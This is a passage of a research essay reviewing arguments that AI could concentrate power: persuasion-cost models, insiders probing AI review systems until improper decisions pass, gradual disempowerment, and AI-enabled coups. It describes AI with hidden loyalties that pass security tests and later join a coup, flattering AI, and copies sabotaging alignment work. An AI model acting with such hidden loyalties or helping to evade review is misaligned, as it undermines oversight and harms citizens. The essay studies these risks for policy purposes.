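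*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that chooses between two policies in each period. The elite's preferred policy can change with circumstances. It can enact its choice only if at least half the public agrees, but it can pay to shift opinion before the decision. Kunievsky assumes that large shifts are disproportionately expensive, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10.

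Suppose, for example, that the cost of shifting public opinion is the square of the shift in percentage points, divided by 100, so a 10-point shift costs 1 and a 20-point shift costs 4. Getting its preferred policy is worth 9 to the elite. The elite and 70 per cent of the public now support policy A, but there is an even chance that the elite will want policy B next year. If the elite does nothing now and then wants B, it will have to pay 4 to bring support for A down to 50 per cent, so its expected cost is 2. If it pays 1 now to bring support down to 60 per cent, it has an even chance of paying another 1 next year, so its expected cost is 1.5. The elite therefore lowers its expected cost by weakening support for a policy it currently favours.

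Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this position either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, and keeps it there once it is evenly split. A divided public is easy to tip either way, which helps the elite if it later changes its mind. Polarisation here means how evenly opinion is split, not how much the two camps dislike each other. The elite need not be selfish, since a well-meaning government would also find a divided public easier to steer.

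Cheaper persuasion speeds this up. In the example, the elite would pay at most 9 to get its way. That buys a shift of 30 points, so the elite cannot overturn a majority of more than 80 per cent. If AI cut the cost of persuasion to a quarter, the same 9 would buy a shift of 60 points, which is enough to overturn any majority.

Competition from a second elite can reverse this result and give the elite in office a reason to build agreement. Kunievsky adds a rival that always wants the opposite policy and takes turns in power. An evenly split public now makes it easy for whoever governs next to change the policy. The elite in office may do better to build a majority so large that the rival will not pay to overturn it, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". In the example, the elite in office can pay 1 to raise support for A from 70 to 80 per cent. The rival would then have to spend 9 to win a policy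 worth 9, so it leaves A in place, and there is an even chance that the first elite will still want A.

But this works only while persuasion is expensive. As the cost falls, the rival can shift opinion further, so a majority has to be larger to be safe. In the example, once the cost drops below 36 per cent of its original level, even unanimous support is not safe. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations with low costs, both rivals push the public towards an even split.

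Kunievsky assumes these costs rather than estimating them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) puts the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot at $48 to $74, against $100 for a traditional campaign, though it finds chatbots much harder to scale up. If costs fell by that proportion in the example, a safe majority would rise from 80 per cent to between 85 and 93, so two rivals would aim for more agreement. The elite acts in advance because large shifts in opinion are disproportionately expensive, and an average cost per voter does not show whether they are. If 20 points cost exactly twice as much as 10, the elite in the example would wait until it needed to change opinion.

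The elite's uncertainty about what it will want in the future matters just as much. Company owners who want low taxes every year gain nothing from keeping the public closely divided on taxes. The model therefore fits politicians who change position as events require better than it fits donors with a fixed interest, who are closer to what most people mean by an elite. Majority rule also matters, because the elite wants public support to stay near the level a policy needs to pass. If a policy needed two-thirds support, the elite would want support near two-thirds, and the public would be less divided.

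### Review rules that outlast their authors

Tools for checking officials can also pass to officials who want to evade them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) considers governments that adopt AI to make administration cheaper and faster. Because a language model's output is uncertain, an agency can't lawfully act on it without adding thresholds, standard reasons and records. These additions help courts and auditors check decisions, but they also give insiders a stable test. Insiders can submit a draft, see whether the system passes or flags it, revise it and try again. Peterson calls the boundary between passing and flagged actions the "alignment surface", and a later executive who wants to escape control inherits it.

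Peterson imagines an executive who wants to turn a regulatory agency against his opponents while appearing to obey the law. With human staff, he must persuade many officers to interpret the rules selectively, and any of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. With an AI review system, his aides can keep revising the paperwork until it passes. If each draft has a 1 per cent chance of passing, doing real damage and surviving later challenges, 10 independent drafts give about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, and 100 drafts give about 63 per cent.

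In Peterson's full model, an autocratic successor can abuse power by openly breaking the rules or while formally following them. Open abuse succeeds with probability F₀, and abuse within the rules succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs. The share of decisions that pass through AI review is x, s is how standardised the review is, η is how easily insiders can exploit it, and μ₀ is the risk that would exist anyway. The probability that at least one route succeeds is 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ).

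More standardisation makes open abuse easier to detect, but each further step helps less than the one before. Meanwhile it keeps making the system easier for insiders to learn. With invented numbers (μ₀ = 0.05 and ηx = 0.4), the total risk falls and then rises:

| Standardisation | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 50% | 5% | 52% |
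| Half (s = 0.5) | 20% | 22% | 38% |
| Full (s = 1) | 15% | 36% | 46% |

Peterson also explains why a government acting in good faith might pass the safest point. Human reviewers can examine only so many doubtful cases, so an agency that puts more decisions through AI must treat fewer of them as doubtful, which means standardising more. A budget crisis could push it much further this way. Rebuilding the system afterwards is expensive, so a later democratic government may undo only part of the change.

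He suggests limiting how many drafts political appointees can test, separating the office that reviews decisions from the one that carries them out, and speeding up appeals. In an extension of the model, better records for auditors never raise the risk, and more uniform approval criteria never lower it. Reforms tend to bring both, so their overall effect can switch between raising and lowering the risk.

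The result depends on standardisation helping insiders to find loopholes faster than it closes them. Peterson concedes that if clearer rules shrink the legal grey area quickly enough, the reversal disappears. Nobody has measured which happens faster, but he offers testable predictions. After a change of government, decisions that pass review but are publicly contested should be more common where AI review covers more of an agency's work, especially where insiders can retry quickly. Agencies that expanded AI review in a crisis should also keep much of it afterwards.

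If Peterson is right, a country could reach the situation in the concentrated-power claim without a coup. Elections would continue, but courts and oversight bodies would no longer reliably reverse what the executive did.

### Three delegations inside government

Peterson's executive can test his machine at leisure, but ordinary officials may understand theirs much less well. *New development* (2026), an article in the journal Public Money and Management, examines three relationships that change when governments adopt AI agents: between officials and the AI systems they use, between senior officials and subordinates who work with AI, and between governments and the private firms that build the systems.

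A benefits office illustrates all three. A caseworker asks an AI system to assess a claim but can't see how it reached its answer. Her manager sees that she approved the claim but can't tell whether she judged it herself or accepted the machine's answer. The ministry that bought the system knows less than the supplier about how it was built and where it fails. The article argues that greater differences in knowledge and conflicting goals can produce "delegation drift" in each relationship, and that they open new gaps in accountability. If a claimant wrongly loses her benefits, the caseworker can blame the system, the manager can blame the caseworker, and the supplier can blame the ministry's specifications.

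This analysis is conceptual. Its main premise, that AI makes agents harder to oversee, could be tested by measurement but may not hold for routine decisions. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, points out that when one of thousands of human adjudicators is biased, correcting one of his decisions on appeal does little for anyone else. If they all used one AI system, a court-ordered correction could reach every case, but a minister's improper instruction could do so just as easily.

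### AI that explains the state

Caputo focuses mainly on how AI could help outsiders understand government, and his article is one of the most detailed versions of the claim that AI could narrow the gap between elites and the public. Governments need experts to regulate complicated technologies, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to follow what the experts do. American law has responded by demanding more records and procedures, which have themselves become hard to follow. Changing one number in the federal standard for fine-particle air pollution took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble. Caputo wants AI to make the state "scrutable", by which he means that people outside an agency can understand what it decided, why, and who was responsible.

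When an agency proposes a rule, it would publish a plain explanation and a chatbot that answers questions with citations to the official record. A shop owner could ask how the rule would affect her and get help writing an objection that the agency has to address. A person whose disability claim failed would receive a letter naming the missing evidence, instead of the form letter citing obscure criteria that he might get today. Congressional staff could ask how an agency's cost–benefit conclusion would change if the agency gave more weight to future harms.

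Caputo expects the largest gains in routine decisions such as benefit claims, where the criteria are fairly clear and the difficulty is the number of cases. In technical rulemaking, AI can explain the evidence but can't remove scientific uncertainty. When a decision depends on values, such as how much safety to give up for faster access to a drug, he thinks AI should set out the options and leave the choice to people. Otherwise a seemingly neutral system could hide a political judgement.

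An agency that runs the chatbot explaining its own proposals has a conflict of interest. Caputo would require agencies to present the best case for the alternatives. He would also have an outside body check samples of the chatbot's answers, and let people sue over slanted ones. Agencies would have to document the purpose, testing and version of each AI system, and follow new procedures when an update amounts to a change in the rule. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. Peterson's model suggests also keeping political appointees from using those audits for practice.

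The proposal assumes that overseers fail mainly because understanding government takes too much time and effort. Caputo admits that AI can't make Congress supervise agencies if its members would rather not. Most legislators in Kalla and Porter's experiment ignored a free dashboard, which suggests that time and effort are not the only obstacles. A claimant who has just lost her income has a much stronger reason to read an explanation than a legislator does, so AI explanations seem more likely to improve individual appeals than congressional oversight.

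### Who watches whom

In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026), not the Benjamin Page who worked with Gilens, describes a hopeful and a dark scenario, both resulting from cheaper monitoring. In the hopeful one, citizens use AI to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and their past statements, and politicians who expect this make fewer dubious claims. He also cites a project Brazilian activists started in 2016. Their software, Rosie, searches the expense claims of members of parliament and publishes the suspicious ones.

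Better tools raise the chance of detection only where the law also requires disclosure. A program like Rosie can check expense claims because politicians have to file them. FirstEnergy's money went through a non-profit that did not have to name its donors publicly, so such a program would have had little to search.

Lionel Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people, in which those who researched political questions with AI became better at telling true information from false. Their gains were similar to those from web search. AI can therefore inform voters, but this experiment gives no reason to think it does so better than web search.

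In the dark scenario, the state monitors the public. In East Germany's final years, the Stasi, its secret police, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, roughly one for every 60 people. AI could let a state watch everyone at a fraction of that cost. The rule about detection applies to dissidents as well as to corrupt officials. Someone who values joining a protest at 10 and faces a penalty of 50 will go if the chance of detection is 15 per cent but stay at home if it is 25 per cent. Better monitoring can therefore protect the public from officials or rulers from the public, depending on who does the monitoring and who controls the penalties.

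The hopeful scenario also requires AI agents to serve the individuals who use them. Lionel Page thinks competition and transparency would have to stop AI companies from slanting what their systems tell people. This assumption is as much about companies as about technology. Researchers can test part of it by checking whether an AI system favors its user or its supplier when the two want different things.

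### Unequal agents

Cheap AI agents could also help the large, scattered groups that Olson thought were hard to organise. In CORE Econ's tariff example, hardly any consumers would send an email to gain €1. If an AI agent could find the proposal, write an objection and submit it, all for 10 cents, 2 million people would have a reason to use one.

Agencies have limited time to read what the public sends them. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026) that the effort of writing to an agency has always kept the volume manageable. Even without advanced AI, activists sent local election offices so many records requests after the 2020 American election that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections. Suppose an agency can read 1,000 comments and ten groups send 100 each, so that every group gets a tenth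 of its attention. If one group uses AI to send 10,000 and staff read a random 1,000, that group will get more than nine-tenths of the agency's attention. If the other nine copy it, each group is back to a tenth, but the agency now has 100,000 comments. It could use AI to sort them, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that errors or bias in the sorting would then determine who gets heard.

People will also have agents of different quality. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. It argues that these inequalities differ from earlier digital divides because agents act for their users and compete directly with one another. A wealthy company could run thousands of agents to dominate a public consultation, while a campaign group might afford only a few. But each extra agent adds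 less when they are all much alike, and as prices fall, a basic agent may become good enough for many purposes.

Whether a basic AI agent is good enough depends on whether anyone is working against it. A person filling in a benefits form needs an agent that understands the rules, and she isn't harmed if someone else has a better one. But if she is in a dispute with a company over a regulation, the company's better agent can defeat hers, even if hers improves every year. Cheap AI is therefore more likely to help people get what the law already promises them than to help them win disputes over what the law should be.

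Sharp and colleagues say that many of the technologies involved, such as automated negotiation, remain "largely unmeasured". They propose tracking who uses agents by income and place, comparing free and paid agents on the same tasks, and setting agents of different quality against each other. By having one agent hide payments and another look for them, researchers could begin to learn whether the official's 15 per cent chance of detection is more likely to rise to 25 per cent or fall to 10.

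## Arguments that AI lets rulers do without the public

In models of detection and persuasion, rulers still need something from the public, such as votes, taxes or willing staff. Several writers argue that AI could remove that need. No modern state has run without human workers, so these writers have little direct evidence, and their case depends on each step of the argument holding.

### Gradual disempowerment

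*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on human labour, so even a selfish employer or minister has some reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook this second influence because it has never been absent.

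Companies that keep people in jobs AI can do better or more cheaply will lose business to companies that don't. As more companies replace workers with AI, wages make up less of the national income and households have less to spend, so companies gain less by making what ordinary people want. AI systems may also take over decisions about what to buy and where to invest, which would leave people with little influence even as consumers.

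Culture changes in a similar way. In the past, a belief that stopped its followers from working or feeding themselves tended to die out with them, which limited the spread of the most harmful ideas. AI systems that write, argue and keep people company don't need food or wages. An idea could therefore spread among these systems, and from them to people, even if it ruined everyone who adopted it.

Governments rely on people as taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants. If most revenue came from AI companies, and machines did the fighting and the paperwork, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens and would have less to fear from a strike. Politicians might still have the formal power to decide, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means.

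Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that gain from replacing workers will use their new wealth to influence both the state and public opinion, and that each success will make them richer. The state may therefore fail to protect jobs, and the public may not turn against the companies that cut them. The paper concludes that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system planning it and without any sudden break.

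This argument combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first, the amplification claim, is that AI will make organizations more effective at following the bad incentives they already have. For example, a social media company already earns more when people scroll for longer than they would like, and better AI will help it keep them scrolling. The usual remedies apply to this problem. If a government fines the company for harmful designs, a more capable AI system will be better at avoiding the fine, either by making the product less harmful or by hiding the harm.

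The other claim is that institutions will stop needing people. This would be a new danger because it affects whether anyone can impose a remedy. A government will fine a company for a harmful product only if it has some reason to care about the people harmed. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. For example, a finding that AI had doubled the success rate of corporate lobbyists would make amplification look more likely, but it would not show whether the state could manage without its citizens' work.

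### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that once AI does most of the valuable work, powerful people and institutions will lose their incentive to invest in everyone else. They adapted the name from the "resource curse", the tendency of some states that depend on oil revenue to neglect their citizens.

Suppose a government can spend 10 on schools, which will raise its citizens' future earnings by 40. If it taxes earnings at 30 per cent, it will get back 12, so even a minister who cares only about revenue will pay for the schools. If AI does most jobs and the same schooling raises earnings by only 10, the government will get back 3 and lose 7. It can still pay for the schools, but it will need a reason other than revenue.

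Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, describes the same mechanism in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing a career. She adds that governments now have a reason to keep people content, because contented people rarely rebel. She expects that governments would mostly cater to AI companies if those companies supplied most of their revenue.

But governments already spend heavily on people who will never repay the cost in taxes, such as pensioners. Pensioners vote, and many younger voters want the state to look after them. The intelligence curse therefore also depends on the claim that votes will lose their power once voters have no labour to withhold. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, doubted this, because people who had fought for decades to get the vote would be outraged to lose it. Hadshar agreed that countries like the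 United States would probably keep the vote. She imagined parties choosing candidates with help from AI systems that favour the technology companies running them. The candidates would then compete to offer the most generous state handouts, while a small group decided foreign policy and investment. The public would mostly lose influence over questions that no candidate raised, so a study like Gilens's could miss the change.

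The obvious remedy is to tax AI and give people the money. *Position* (2026) argues for a tax on AI use and urges governments to pass it before they lose all incentive to do so. Acting early makes sense, but the more a government earns from AI, the less it depends on its citizens' wages, and this reduced dependence is the cause of the original problem.

Tom Davidson, who also works at Forethought, has suggested a way to reduce this problem. The state would give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them withdraw only the returns. People would then have their own income and would not need a new grant each year. Kulveit's general answer to plans of this kind is that property rights also depend on the state to enforce them. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work. If human work had no value, people who lost their investments could not earn a living,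 so they would rely even more on the government, which would no longer need them.

### Coups with few accomplices

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending harm, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers people who set out to seize power. The paper assumes that AI will surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that it could replace the soldiers, officials and workers on whom even a dictator now depends.

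Suppose a president wants to cancel an election and needs the cooperation of five officials: the heads of the army, the police, the treasury, the election office and the state broadcaster. Each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do, and one refusal stops the plan. The plan succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If obedient AI systems replace four of the officials, only one person can refuse, and the chance of success rises to 80 per cent.

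AI matters more when a plan needs more people. With 20 officials, the plan would succeed about 1 per cent of the time, but replacing 19 of them with AI would again raise the figure to 80 per cent. But real officials watch one another, and the example overstates the effect of AI when they copy one another. If the five officials would either all cooperate or all refuse, the plan would already have an 80 per cent chance with human staff, and replacing four of them would not improve it.

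It also assumes that the AI always obeys. Suppose the four AI officials are copies of one model with strict rules against helping with a coup, and the model refuses 90 per cent of the time. All four copies refuse together, so the plan succeeds only 8 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.1), far less often than with human officials. AI could therefore make coups harder or easier, depending on whose orders it puts first and who can change that.

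Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a would-be ruler could get obedient AI. The most direct is to make it openly loyal to one leader. A head of state could insist that military AI put his commands above the law, and rivalry with other countries could rush the armed forces into using it without proper safeguards. After a coup, strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace his own supporters with AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that no regime can be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but that it would be much easier to make AI supporters permanently loyal.

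The AI could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might tell the company's AI staff to build the next generation of systems so that they secretly serve him. Those systems would pass the loyalty on to the systems they helped to design. Military robots built this way could pass every security test and still take part in a coup after the army deployed them. A few compromised systems could be the source of an entire AI workforce, whereas human spies have to be recruited one at a time.

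A third possibility is that a few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI use it to plan, persuade and hack until they are strong enough to take over. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines how this could begin inside AI companies, which can use their most advanced systems without releasing them. It also describes how a company could gain power over the state without anyone planning a coup, if the government came to depend on that one company's AI for critical operations.

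Davidson and colleagues propose a countermeasure for each of these dangers: rules against using AI for a coup, audits that search for hidden loyalties, and access to the best systems for more than one institution. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In the example, if four suppliers each provided one AI official, and each official had an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing, the president's chance of success would fall back to 33 per cent.

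This whole argument is about AI that can replace soldiers and senior officials, not just help them with their work. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that if AI never improved beyond its level at the time, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not the extreme kind. A would-be dictator also has to trust the AI. If he suspects it is misaligned, he may decide it is too dangerous to use, since it could turn on him as well.

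### Would a small elite stay in charge?

Davidson accepts that gradual disempowerment could leave most people powerless, but he doubts that it would leave everyone powerless. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners still benefit from them. Wages may disappear, but the income will go to people who own capital. Those people will also decide which news and entertainment to pay for, so their tastes will shape culture. Presidents and chief executives can ask a truthful AI adviser whether they are about to lose control. Davidson therefore expects that, without misaligned AI, a small elite would remain in charge. He asks how, in practice, the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power when they could see it coming and only a few dozen people would have to agree to stop it.

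Kulveit replies that a few dozen people do not control large organisations. In his view, the person at the top often serves the organisation more than they control it. His example is Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the king's name, though he now has little say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. Kulveit expects government AI to serve the institution in the same way, while the people in office approve whatever it proposes. If the AI served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and he thinks both the state and its citizens would fight that.

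He also rejects the idea that wealthy consumers would keep culture under control. People get many of their preferences from the culture around them, so whoever produces most of it strongly influences what consumers want. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money already influence the political opinions of some very rich Americans.

The disagreement depends partly on how much leaders lose to competitors if they hold back from using AI. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One lets AI make its decisions and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 7 per cent. After 20 years the cautious company would still have about 37 per cent of their combined business, which leaves plenty of time to agree on common rules. If the growth rates were 30 and 10 per cent, its share would fall to about 3 per cent, and its leaders' caution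 would hardly matter. Kulveit's argument depends on something like the second case, and nobody knows how large the difference would be. Davidson thinks competition would be manageable because there are few leading countries and companies, and governments can regulate the companies.

Kulveit's royal example is weaker than it looks because, as one critic pointed out, English kings had their power taken from them rather than losing it gradually. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, James II lost his throne in 1688, and later monarchs had good reason to give way peacefully. Each time, the power went to other people. Similarly, a chief executive who refuses to launch a profitable but harmful product may lose his job, but a board of directors makes that decision, and shareholders choose the board. A leader who serves his institution is usually serving other people within it. All humans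 would lose control only if nobody in the chain, alone or together, could change the AI's instructions.

Kulveit has better support in how AI could change what a ruler depends on. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI increases what a state can do but makes its ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. The president who replaced four officials no longer needs their consent, but he now needs the supplier to keep the software running. This may simply give power to the supplier's executives, who are also a small elite. There would be nobody in charge only if the executives also relied on AI systems they could not understand or replace. By then, the AI would be misaligned in the sense that matters to Davidson, because it would be pursuing something its owners did not intend.

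Much of the argument is about what "aligned" means. An AI system could do exactly what its developer approves and still serve an institution whose interests differ from those of any person in it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises this question about a private company that builds AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. If the AI obeyed the chief executive and the company came to govern, the result would probably be autocracy. If the AI followed the company's formal rules instead, the chief executive could still outwit the board or collude with it.

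Davidson tried to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagined around 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and customers who prefer AI that flatters them. Companies would stop offering systems that warned people about the loss of control, because those systems would sell badly and the warnings would make the companies look bad. Leaders would gradually adopt beliefs that justified what competition was pushing them to do. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still guessed that if technical alignment were solved, all humans losing power was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

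He also doubted that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. If it was mostly trustworthy, people could use millions of copies to fix the remaining faults. If the copies sabotaged that work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. But this assumes people would choose to fix the faults, and the customers in his own story like the flattery.

Davidson has the better argument about the few people at the very top, who could act together and would have strong reasons to do so. Kulveit's point applies more to the thousands of ministers, managers and directors below them, who can each lose their position by resisting. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a stronger argument for the concentrated-power claim than for the loss-of-control claim, unless the AI is also misaligned. Ordinary citizens would lose their say either way, but the difference matters to anyone trying to prevent that, because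 limits on the people at the top could work only if those people are still in charge.

### An AI representative for everyone

Some people who accept these dangers propose giving everyone a personal AI representative. It would know its user's interests, follow politics and business on their behalf, and negotiate with other people's representatives. In one version, the government would give every citizen an equally powerful system, and these systems would debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such representatives, and Kulveit thinks they would help somewhat.

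But he does not think they would solve the problem, because companies and states could afford better ones. Sharp and colleagues also worry about this inequality. Today a company's expensive lawyers are still human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outthink them, but Kulveit expects a cheap AI system to lose to a more powerful one.

Companies would also gain more from coordination than citizens would. A large company now relies on thousands of employees, who misunderstand each other and have aims of their own. AI systems that share information and a single goal could avoid many of these problems. Citizens' representatives would find it harder to act together because they would represent people with different goals.

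That is only a partial answer to the proposal. AI representatives could also do much of the organising that Olson thought large groups found so hard. A million tenants with similar complaints might be able to bargain as a group. Kulveit has also said that a lack of money forced his group to cut its experiments on bargaining between stronger and weaker AI systems almost to nothing, so his expectation that the cheaper system will lose is largely untested.

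A more basic difficulty is that even a good negotiator needs something to bargain with. Tenants can withhold rent and workers their labour. But if a company no longer needs its workers, even a brilliant representative can only make requests on their behalf. Votes would still give citizens some leverage, but only if officials and soldiers, or the AI systems that replaced them, carried out the result. Kulveit similarly thinks people would need a state committed to keeping them powerful, in addition to any AI that represents them individually.

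### Most elites would lose too

Extreme concentration of power would be bad for most of the people who are powerful today. Senators, generals, judges, newspaper owners and the heads of most companies would lose influence if a handful of people made every important decision. Olson's argument about small groups makes this a serious objection, because elites are few, have a lot at stake and can organise easily. Qureshi, summarising her interview with Hadshar, calls it the strongest objection to Hadshar's view.

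Hadshar answers that people can only resist what they understand. AI may change society so quickly that even well-informed people lose track of who controls what. People gaining power may also hide it or deliberately spread confusion. Judges and journalists will probably need AI to sort through the growing volume of information, and the companies that build the AI may bias its advice in their own favour, deliberately or by accident. Hadshar worries more about bias too slight for anyone to notice than about crude bias, which might lead people to stop using AI.

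Elites might also fail to resist even if they fully understood the situation. Suppose 100 powerful people each have 1 unit of power, and a plan would give 5 of them 15 units each and leave the rest with nothing. Someone with an average chance of winning, 5 per cent, would expect to end up with 0.75 units, so they should oppose the plan. But anyone who put their chance above about 7 per cent would expect to gain. Ambitious people often rate their chances highly, and some, such as the chief executive of the leading AI company, would have good reason to. Others might join because they feared that a rival would act first.

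The objection still has some force, since a plan needs to fool or recruit many elites, while a few well-placed opponents could stop it. Hadshar points out that powerful people act strategically today and that she has seen no sign of them suddenly becoming sensible when the stakes rise, though she does not claim that elites are bound to fail. Researchers could help assess her claim about confusion by testing whether officials who rely on AI advice are worse at noticing when a supplier gains influence over them.

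### How quickly AI spreads

All these arguments also depend on the assumption that AI will replace people faster than institutions can adapt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. Each step takes time, and they think the last could take decades.

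Narayanan and Kapoor mainly compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little when they just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned the building and the production process, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults said they had used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and they think more and more human work will consist of supervising AI.

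AI has improved very quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. This does not refute their argument, which is mainly about adoption, because software is unusually easy to test and deliver. But it shows that adoption can take far less than 40 years in some kinds of work, including building better AI.

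Fear of other people's AI can also speed up adoption. Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that AI now finds so many weaknesses in important software that developers need AI to repair them in time. She expects auditors, police forces and armies to face similar pressure. An army that would prefer to wait 20 years before adopting AI may feel unable to if a rival adopts it sooner.

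Slow adoption protects people better against some of these dangers than others. The intelligence curse requires AI to replace workers across most of the economy. A coup might require AI to replace people in only one army or a few government departments. Exclusive access requires even less adoption, because a company could use a powerful system internally while most offices were still learning to use an older one. Slow adoption elsewhere might help the company, since everyone else would be less prepared.

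For now, competition limits that danger. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in capability. A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubled once a year, a company with a three-month lead would be about 19 per cent more capable than its nearest rival. If AI took over AI research and capability doubled every month, the same lead would make the company eight times as capable. Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt that progress in the laboratory could turn into power over the world so quickly.

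*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose control. Wars, chip shortages or political opposition could interrupt that progress. Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, whereas they might discover a coup too late. If Kulveit is right, however, people would be losing the means to respond while they were still learning about the problem.

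### A 23 per cent estimate

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026), a writer who uses the name nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

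These conditions make the figure easy to misread. Someone who saw only a 50 per cent chance of both holding would put the risk from this route at about 11.5 per cent, plus whatever risk they saw in other circumstances. Because the second condition rules out misaligned AI, the estimate starts from Davidson's side of the argument with Kulveit and has no bearing on the loss-of-control claim.

More than half of the estimated risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent. If the estimate is right, people who worry about concentrated power should pay at least as much attention to presidents as to technology executives. Unlike the other routes, the autocratic one begins in a country where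 the public already has little power and extends that situation to everyone else.

The numbers are the judgement of one person, nonplus, who combined gut estimates of the overall risk with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates. The ranges are wide. Such a model can help someone find contradictions among their guesses, but not confirm that the guesses are right. The estimate is also not fully independent of the arguments it draws on, since it also appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, where Davidson and Hadshar work. There are no past cases from which to calculate how often such a thing happens.

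The reasons behind nonplus's overall estimate are easier to check than the estimate itself. nonplus gives companies acting alone a fairly low chance because their own government could see them becoming too powerful and stop them. That reason would weaken if a company kept its most capable systems to itself, or if the government could no longer operate without the company's systems.

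## Historical evidence on rulers who need their citizens less

The arguments about gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse both depend on the historical claim that rulers have treated people well because they needed their work, taxes and military service. Researchers can test parts of this claim because some rulers have relied on oil revenue, some countries have stopped using mass armies, and some soldiers have refused to fire on crowds.

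### Did being needed protect people?

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that competition between states produced democracy. In his account, states that educated their people and gave them political power did better than states that didn't, because they had better armies and more productive economies. He says Western governments have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us".

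Duvenaud explains tolerance of protest in a similar way. People with jobs can't block roads all day, and employers need workers who can move around without asking permission. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job and plenty of time to agitate, he expects governments would restrict protest in order to survive. He calls himself an amateur in this kind of history and hopes historians and economists will do better.

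But many rulers who badly needed labour took it by force. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that serfdom and slavery tend to appear where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, because free workers there could demand high wages or leave to farm for themselves. Russian landlords tied peasants to their estates for this reason.

The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf are a modern example. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens are about a tenth of the population, and foreigners do most of the work. Citizens get free health care and well-paid government jobs, while foreign workers who strike risk deportation. These states therefore treat the workers they depend on most worse than they treat their own citizens. Being needed seems to protect people only if they can refuse to work and would do the work less well if forced.

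### Oil and democracy

A government that sells oil needs less tax from its citizens, and oil production employs few of them. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) tested whether this makes governments less democratic by comparing 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how fuel exports, as a share of the economy, affected that score five years later, after allowing for the country's earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population and membership in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

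When fuel exports were higher by 14 per cent of GDP (one standard deviation), the democracy score was 0.49 points lower. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. Farming employs many more people than oil does, so the difference fits the idea that rulers give more to people whose work they need. But farm exports also bring governments less money, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

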